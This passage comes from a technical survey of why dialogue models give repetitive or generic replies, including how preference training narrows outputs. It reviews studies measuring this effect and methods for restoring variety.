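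Discouraging common words this way can lead the model to pad its replies with rarer words that don't belong. A rise in perplexity is an early sign of this, and here it rose from 11.4 to 14.4 at the strongest setting. The direct check is to compare the average NIDF of the model's replies with that of human replies and to ask people whether the model's replies make sense.

### Latent variables

All these losses discourage particular replies, whereas latent-variable models try to represent the choice among replies. Before writing a reply, the program draws a random list of numbers, $z$, which the decoder uses throughout. *A Hierarchical Latent Variable Encoder-Decoder Model for Generating Dialogues* (Serban, Sordoni and colleagues, 2016) presents a model called VHRED, in which $z$ is meant to hold high-level decisions such as topic or sentiment. In *Learning Discourse-level Diversity for Neural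 Dialog Models using Conditional Variational Autoencoders* (Zhao, Zhao and Eskenazi, 2017), $z$ is meant to hold whatever the message leaves open, such as the speaker's hobby.

In the Saturday example, suppose $z$ selects either one of ten topics, each covering 20 of the specific replies, or a leftover group containing "I don't know" and the rare replies. Each topic has a probability of 8%, and the leftover group has 20%. Within a topic, each reply has a probability of 5%, so search returns a specific reply. Search returns "I don't know" only when $z$ selects the leftover group, so the share of "I don't know" replies falls from 100% to 20%.

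Nobody labels the training replies with their topics, so the model has to learn $z$ by itself. During training, a recognition network reads the message and the real reply and proposes a distribution $r(z|S,T)$. The model then maximises a lower bound on the log-probability of the reply:

$$\log p(T|S) \ \ge\ \mathbb{E}_{r(z|S,T)}\big[\log p(T|z,S)\big] - \mathrm{KL}\big(r(z|S,T)\,\|\,p(z|S)\big)$$

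The first term rewards a $z$ that helps the decoder predict the reply. The second penalizes information in $z$ that the message alone doesn't provide, because when talking to a user, the chatbot has to draw $z$ from $p(z|S)$ without seeing the reply.

The KL term penalizes the model for storing information in $z$, which encourages the decoder to ignore $z$. A decoder that sees the previous words can already predict the next one fairly well, and *Effective Estimation of Deep Generative Language Models* (2019) describes an argument that a model will not use $z$ for anything it can learn without it. The KL term then drops to zero, a failure known as posterior collapse. *On Posterior Collapse and Encoder Feature Dispersion in Sequence VAEs* (2019) treats a KL term close to zero as the usual sign of this failure.

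Zhao and colleagues measured posterior collapse on news sentences and tried two remedies. Annealing gradually increases the weight of the KL term during training. The bag-of-words loss makes the network predict all the words of the text from $z$, regardless of order, so that it can't rely on the previous word.

| Training | KL term | Perplexity when reconstructing the text |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Standard | 0.05 | 122.0 |
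| Annealing | 2.02 | 111.5 |
| Bag-of-words loss | 7.41 | 97.7 |
| Both | 15.94 | 73.0 |

With annealing alone, the model went back to ignoring $z$ once the KL penalty reached its full weight. Serban and colleagues also needed annealing, and they hid 25% of the previous words from the decoder as well.

Zhao and colleagues' comparison partly answers Jiang and de Rijke's objection that the variety comes only from the random input. Both models in the comparison used random sampling. The baseline drew each word at random, while their model drew $z$ at random and then used greedy search. They labelled every reply by its function, such as a statement or a question. Their model's replies covered more of the functions found in human replies (recall of .604 against .514), but a smaller share of its replies had a function that people had used (precision of .704 against .736). Random variation over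 the whole reply therefore gave more useful variety than random variation over single words, with some loss of accuracy.

An evaluator can test the objection more directly by keeping the sampled $z$ fixed and changing the message. If the replies hardly change, their variety depends little on the conversation.

The gains for users were small. Serban and colleagues asked workers which of two Twitter replies was more appropriate. The workers preferred VHRED to a plain recurrent network by 41.9% to 36.8% in long conversations, but preferred the plain network by 42.5% to 32.3% in short ones. Serban and colleagues attributed the plain network's lead in short conversations to its safe replies, which suit more conversations. VHRED's word entropy was 6.88 bits, compared with 6.75 for the plain network and 8.10 for people. In Wu and colleagues' experiment, a latent-variable model raised the share of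 informative replies from 27.0% to 30.0%.

The side effects to test for are collapse and incoherence. The KL term shows collapse, and precision against several human references or a sensibleness rating would show incoherence.

### Persona, topic and knowledge

A random $z$ stands in for facts that the model doesn't have. Supplying those facts narrows the acceptable replies directly. "How old are you?" has dozens of plausible answers if the speaker is unknown, but only one if the speaker's profile gives an age.

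If 200 specific replies are equally likely, a stock phrase needs a probability of only about 0.5% to be more likely than any of them. If a profile or topic leaves only ten plausible specific replies, the phrase needs about 9%. The speaker can still say "I don't know" 2% of the time, but search will no longer choose it. Unlike a filter or a penalty, adding a profile or topic leaves the model free to match what people say.

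Early systems added different kinds of information to the model's input. Zhao and colleagues describe one that encoded the speaker's background and style, and another that added a topic computed from the conversation. Other systems draw on written knowledge, such as passages from Wikipedia. The conditional training described earlier also adds an input, which tells the decoder how specific to be but supplies no facts. Csaky and colleagues point out that these methods need annotated conversations, and such datasets are often small or don't exist.

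A model given extra text may simply copy it. Margaret Li and colleagues measured this on Wizard of Wikipedia, in which one speaker has passages to draw on. On average, 44.1% of the word sequences in the model's replies also appeared in the conversation or the passages, compared with 16.0% for people. Unlikelihood training against copied sequences lowered the model's share to 22.9%, but F1 also fell, from .368 to .346. The share of copied sequences, compared with the human share, is a better measure to report than any measure of rare words, because those all give a copied passage a high score for specificity.

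Giving a model a persona adds the risk that it will contradict itself. Margaret Li and colleagues gave a model pairs of candidate lines, one that contradicted an earlier statement and one that was neutral. The model scored the neutral line better only 18% of the time, perhaps because a contradiction repeats so many of the earlier words. After unlikelihood training on labelled contradictions, it did so 78% of the time, and its perplexity on ordinary chat rose only from 11.4 to 11.9. The same test would show whether a new persona model tends to contradict itself.

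### Which methods are still in use

Conditioning replies on extra information has lasted best. Current chatbots take instructions, user profiles and retrieved documents as text in the prompt, so developers no longer need a special network for each kind of information. Nakano and colleagues (2025) rely on invented personas to simulate interviewees, and researchers were still studying retrieval for personalised dialogue in 2026.

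Filtering is also routine, although developers of large models mostly remove duplicates and low-quality text rather than high-entropy replies. Data preparation for DialoGPT and Meena already included removing very common lines.

The special losses have mostly survived in other forms. Direct preference optimization, a common way to train on human preferences, compares two replies to the same message, as Wu and colleagues' penalty does. Its worse reply was rejected by people or a scoring model, so it is a much more useful negative example than a random line. Unlikelihood training was still part of research on knowledge-based dialogue in 2023, when *Multi-level Adaptive Contrastive Learning for Knowledge Internalization in Dialogue Generation* described it as a remedy for repetition and overused words. Frequency weights and He and Glass's procedure seem to have dropped out of general use.

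Latent variables were still used after pretrained models arrived. *DialogVED* (2022) pretrained a dialogue model with a latent variable and still needed the bag-of-words loss to prevent collapse, along with a set minimum below which shrinking the KL term no longer reduced the loss. *A Personalized Dialogue Generator with Implicit User Persona Detection* (2022) added a penalty when different inputs produced nearly the same distribution for $z$. Large language models now give varied replies through sampling and prompts, without a variable that can collapse, and latent-variable chatbots appear to have become rare.

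## Stock phrasing in models trained on human preferences

Current chat models seldom answer "I don't know" to everything, but they often give nearly the same answer to the same question each time, even when sampling at a temperature of 1. In an example from *Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025), two models from the Qwen family were asked for a social media page motto about success and wealth, and both wrote "Empower Your Journey: Unlock Success, Build Wealth, Transform Yourself." A rater who saw only one of these answers would find it sensible and on topic. Detecting the repetition requires comparing several answers to the same request.

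### How preference training narrows the choice

Developers usually train a chat model in stages. They start with a very large body of text and continue with example conversations, a step called supervised fine-tuning. Both stages use the likelihood objective, so a perfect model would still give each reply its share in the data. Next, people compare pairs of replies, and developers train a second network, the reward model, to predict which reply people will prefer. They then adjust the chat model so that its replies get high scores from the reward model. (Direct preference optimization learns from the pairs without a separate reward model.)

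Chen, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *Post-training Large Language Models for Diverse High-Quality Responses*, write the usual objective for this last stage as

$$\max_q\ \ \mathbb{E}_{T\sim q}\,[\,r(S,T)\,] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p_0)$$

Here $r(S,T)$ is the score of reply $T$ to message $S$, $p_0$ is the model before this stage and $q$ is the model after it. The KL term penalises $q$ for moving away from $p_0$, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. The best possible $q$ is

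$$q(T|S) = \frac{p_0(T|S)\,e^{r(S,T)/\beta}}{\sum_{T'} p_0(T'|S)\,e^{r(S,T')/\beta}}$$

Training multiplies each reply's old probability by a weight that grows exponentially with the score the reward model gives it. Suppose a user asks "What could I do on Saturday?" and the model starts with 200 equally likely suggestions. If the reward model gives a walk in the park one point more than each of the other 199, training makes the walk more likely than any other suggestion.

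| Penalty β | Weight on the walk | Probability of the walk | Different suggestions in 50 samples |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before this stage | – | 0.5% | 44 |
| 1 | 2.7 | 1.3% | 44 |
| 0.2 | 148 | 43% | 28 |
| 0.1 | 22,026 | 99% | 1.4 |

The walk scores one point higher in every row, and only the penalty changes. Real training stops before reaching this optimum, so the table indicates the direction of the effect but not its size in any actual chatbot.

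In the original Saturday example of an older chatbot, "I don't know" was the most likely reply, but sampling returned it only one time in fifty. Here the most likely reply has 43% or 99% of the probability, so sampling returns it that often. Raising the temperature helps only partly. A temperature of 2 applied to whole replies would bring the 99% back down to 43%, but decoders apply temperature to each word, which also makes wrong words more likely.

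Beam search favours stock phrases because many people use exactly the same words. After preference training, a model instead favours the kind of reply that scored highest, which can be detailed and friendly.

If all 200 suggestions had the same score, the weights would cancel out and nothing would change, so the argument depends on why equally good replies get different scores. One reason, according to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), is typicality bias, raters' tendency to prefer familiar text to novel text. Another is error in the reward model. Liwei Jiang and colleagues collected 25 ratings for each of 750 answers to open-ended requests and 25 judgments on each of 500 pairs. Reward models agreed less with the average person when the answers were of similar quality. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because any scorer's correlation with people falls once the clearly good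 and clearly bad answers are removed. But even small arbitrary differences in score are enough for the mechanism to work, because the exponential magnifies them.

The process can also sustain itself. In reinforcement learning, the model learns from scores on its own samples, and *PRISM* (2026) points out that once those samples are all variants of one solution, the scores provide no information about alternatives.

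Yilei Chen and colleagues demonstrated the effect on a small scale by training a model to recommend a city to visit. When they trained it on reward alone and sampled 100 recommendations at a temperature of 1, it tended to name the same city repeatedly.

Preference training is probably not the only cause of stock phrasing. *The Price of Format* (2025) reports that chat models generally produce more varied output when the structural formatting normally placed around a message is removed.

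### Fifty answers to the same request

Liwei Jiang and colleagues tested how similar models' answers are by sampling 50 answers from each model to each of 100 open-ended requests from real chatbot conversations. The main results cover 25 models. They measured the similarity of the answers with embeddings. In 79% of cases, the average similarity between a model's answers to one request was above .8. Different models also gave similar answers, with average similarities between .71 and .82, and some shared whole phrases. For example, DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o both opened an advertisement with "Elevate your iPhone with our".

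A similarity of .8 sounds very high, but it needs a point of comparison. *Artificial Hivemind* mentions answers to unrelated requests, which score between .1 and .2. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, argue that this is too easy a standard, because any two answers to one request share a topic and a format. They used the original data to find pairs that answer the same request with different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief:

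| Pairs of answers | Share with a similarity above .8 |
| --- | --- |
| Different requests | 0.05% |
| Same request, different ideas | 20–32% |
| Same request, all pairs from one model | 61% |

The last figure comes from a sampling method meant to increase variety, and ordinary sampling produced responses at least as similar. So the models repeat themselves two or three times as much as the shared topic explains, but much of the raw similarity arises because the responses answer the same question.

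Schaeffer and colleagues also checked the original study's main example, a request for a metaphor about time. They collected 750 answers from 15 newer models and had a language model label what each answer compared time to. A river appeared in 80.5% of them, and in 90.2% of the answers from the original study. However, time was among the least varied of the 12 topics they tried. The river is also one of the oldest human metaphors for time, so people might favour it too, but neither study collected human answers to compare.

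D K and Hatzel (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Always Tell The Same Stories?*, did have human writing. They took 44 story prompts from a Reddit forum, each with two short human stories posted within 15 minutes of each other, and had ten models write two stories per prompt. Each test presents a reference story and two candidates, and asks which candidate has the more similar plot. If one candidate has the same author as the reference, a writer with no habits would win about half the time. (For people, the "same author" means any other person.)

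A program made the 53,240 comparisons by having GPT-5 break each story into themes, actions and outcomes, then comparing their embeddings. Its judgments agreed with those of human judges 82% of the time. Most models' stories matched another story by the same model in 80% to 90% of comparisons, while human stories matched another human story in 30.8%.

A figure below 50% means that a person's story usually resembled a model's story more than it resembled another person's. D K and Hatzel think that leading models produce something like an average story, which is fairly close to everyone's, while two people's stories can be very different. The human figure depends heavily on which models people are compared with, though. In a separate analysis with a model judge, it was 6.8% against four leading models of early 2026 and 50.0% against three small OLMo models, whose stories were less like human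 ones.

Those three OLMo models provide the most direct evidence about preference training, because they are successive stages of one model. The version with only supervised fine-tuning matched itself least often of all ten models, at 62.6%. It was also the only one that temperature affected much. As the temperature rose from 0.2 to 1.0, its self-match rate, measured by a different automatic judge, fell from 99.2% to 76.9%, while the versions with preference training barely changed. This is what we would expect if the later stages concentrate the probability on a few plots. However, these results come from one small model family, and even the supervised version was much more repetitive than people. Schaeffer and colleagues cite a 2024 experiment by Kirk and colleagues that also found less variety after preference training than after supervised fine-tuning.

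The next-turn study described earlier, *Evaluating Large Language Models on conversational African American English*, is closer to ordinary chat. Each of its three model set-ups wrote 50 continuations per interview excerpt. These overlapped heavily (Self-BLEU of .71 to .84), partly because all 50 followed the same summary. The study had only one human continuation per excerpt and no versions of the models without preference training, so the scores can't show whether people would have varied more or which stage of training caused the overlap.

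In the study's human comparison, a linguist judged pairs of single continuations without seeing the other 49. GPT-4.1 mini, the least varied model, won 72% and 76% of its comparisons with the two Gemini set-ups. Its longer turns may explain much of this preference, but judgments of single replies give developers no reason to fix repetition, which helps explain why the problem persists.

*NoveltyBench* (Zhang, Diddee and colleagues, 2025) compared 20 leading models with human writers on prompts that invite different answers. The models gave significantly less varied answers than the people did, and larger models often gave less varied answers than smaller ones from the same family.

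### Why fine-tuned models can still use varied words

The Pythia study seems to point the other way. Zixun Chen and colleagues found that training on conversations raised word variety towards human levels. The table gives the ratio of different words to all words for their largest model, with 6.9 billion parameters:

| Conversations | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning | Reference replies |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
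| Dolly | .31 | .78 | .82 |
| Open Assistant | .32 | .65 | .73 |
| ShareGPT | .36 | .55 | .65 |

The Pythia ratio is computed within a single reply, so it rises when a model stops looping or repeating a phrase, while the pooled score also reflects repetition across replies. Suppose a model always answers the Saturday question with "Take a walk in the park and then have lunch outside". All 11 words are different, so each reply scores 1. Fifty copies contain 550 words but only 11 different ones, so the pooled score is .02.

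The repetition could also go undetected in a test set with one reply to each of many messages. If a model always compares time to a river and love to a garden, its replies to prompts about time and love differ from each other, so distinct-2 across the test set can still be high.

The Pythia models were also trained differently, with supervised fine-tuning only. This trains a model to match the data, without a reward model that favours one answer. Their results therefore don't conflict with the OLMo results, where the supervised version was the least repetitive.

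### Changing the tests

Older measures such as distinct-n, the repeat share and the most common reply's share of the output can still show whether a model answers different messages in the same words. Sampling at a temperature of 1 is also still useful, but the evaluator should now expect that changing the decoder won't solve the problem. Asking whether a reply is specific is much less useful, since a model can give the same specific answer every time.

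The main addition to the detection methods is to collect perhaps 50 answers to the same prompt and count the different ideas among them. *Creative Preference Optimization* (2025) describes how NoveltyBench does this. The benchmark's developers labelled 1,100 pairs of answers to help decide when two answers are equivalent, and a model's score is the number of groups of equivalent answers in its samples. Another score accounts for quality and for a user's patience, meaning the chance that the user asks for one more answer. With a patience of 0.8, only 13% of users would see a tenth answer, so variety among the first few matters most.

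Embedding similarity is a poor substitute for counting ideas. *SafeTalkCoach* (Tabarsi, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared six methods of generating conversations between parents and teenagers. Asking one model for many conversations in a single prompt gave the highest embedding diversity (.41, against .30 for the paper's own system), but these conversations followed nearly the same pattern and differed mainly in the points they covered.

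Opening phrases should be counted separately. The evaluator can take the first four words of each reply to several hundred unrelated messages and report the share of replies that use the most common opening. BlenderBot's developers used a similar count to find that it overused "Do you have". The list of stock phrases should come from the model's own output, because "I don't know" is no longer the phrase to look for.

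Both counts need a human baseline from many people. One person who answered the same question 50 times would also repeat themselves, but a chatbot that serves millions of users takes the place of many different advisers and writers, so a crowd is the right comparison for that use. Collecting the answers is harder than it used to be. Schaeffer and colleagues dropped a small pilot with crowd workers because they suspected that a language model had written most of the submissions.

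### Asking for several answers

The easiest remedy is to ask the model for several answers, either all at once or one after another. In the mathematics experiment by Troshin and colleagues, both methods made the answers of all five models more varied, and accuracy fell by more than four points in only two of the ten comparisons. Asking for all the answers at once often produced only two to four usable ones, and asking for them one after another is slower because the requests can't run in parallel.

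Lee and colleagues had small models write five different replies, then chose one to send using a preference model they had trained on people's choices between such replies. They report more varied conversation with no loss of coherence. But if the five candidates are much the same each time, the preference model will keep picking the same one. Choosing at random among the candidates that pass a quality check would avoid this.

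Prompting works less well against deeper kinds of sameness. D K and Hatzel showed each model all the earlier stories for a prompt, including those by other models, and told it to write something as different as possible. Each model's stories became less alike, but the models' stories still resembled each other far more than they resembled people's stories.

Schaeffer and colleagues tried five new wordings of the metaphor request, such as one that casts the model as a poet with startling imagery. Among answers that a labelling model could classify, the strongest wordings cut the most common idea's share from 48% to about 35%. The number of different ideas rose from 3.3 to about 4, which could be chance, and the share of answers that the labelling model couldn't classify roughly doubled. The researchers didn't test whether the new metaphors were good.

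In verbalized sampling, the user asks a model for several replies, such as five jokes about coffee, with a probability for each, and a program draws one according to those probabilities. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* recommends it as a way to get around typicality bias without training. The model writes the probabilities as text, so they may not match how often people would tell each joke.

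*No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) found that verbalized sampling did about as well as, or worse than, a plain request for all the answers. For lists of up to 100 answers to simple questions, the original verbalized prompt reached a coverage score of 77.6% with GPT-4o and 89.3% with Llama 8B, while the plain request reached 92.8% and 92.4%. The method's benefit may therefore come from the list rather than the probabilities. Both prompts require the model to write several answers for each one the user sees.

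### Rewarding variety during training

If preference training causes the narrowing, developers can change its objective. Yilei Chen and colleagues sample a group of $k$ replies to each message and add a term for the whole group:

$$\sum_{i=1}^{k} r(S,T_i) + \alpha\log\det L$$

Each entry of the matrix $L$ is the similarity between the embeddings of two replies, and $\alpha$ sets how much variety counts relative to quality. The usual KL penalty still applies. For two replies with similarity $s$, the determinant of $L$ is $1-s^2$, which is 1 for unrelated replies, 0.75 for a similarity of 0.5, and 0 for identical replies.

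A simpler reward, the average distance between replies, can be large even if half the replies name one city and the other half name a very different one. The determinant avoids this problem because it is 0 whenever any two replies are identical. In the city experiment, the model trained with the distance reward mostly named two major cities, while the model trained with the determinant reward named the widest range.

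The logarithm of 0 is minus infinity, which makes training unstable, so they add 1 to each diagonal entry of $L$. Two identical replies then score $\log 3$, or 1.10, and two unrelated ones score $\log 4$, or 1.39, so the training signal is bounded but much weaker.

They tested the method on mathematics, summaries, stories and following instructions, and report much more variety in meaning with no loss of quality. The method needs a group of replies and their embeddings for each training message, and it adds a setting, $\alpha$, to tune. Because it relies on embeddings, a model can raise the determinant by changing the details of the same basic answer, as in the parent–teenager conversations, so the results need a check that counts distinct ideas.

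*Not All Layers Need Tuning* (2026) restores some layers to their state before the later training. This raised variety in three model families while keeping most answers correct, and it still helped when the prompt used verbalized sampling. The result also supports the explanation that the later training causes stock phrasing, since the restored layers must have held alternatives that this training had made less likely.
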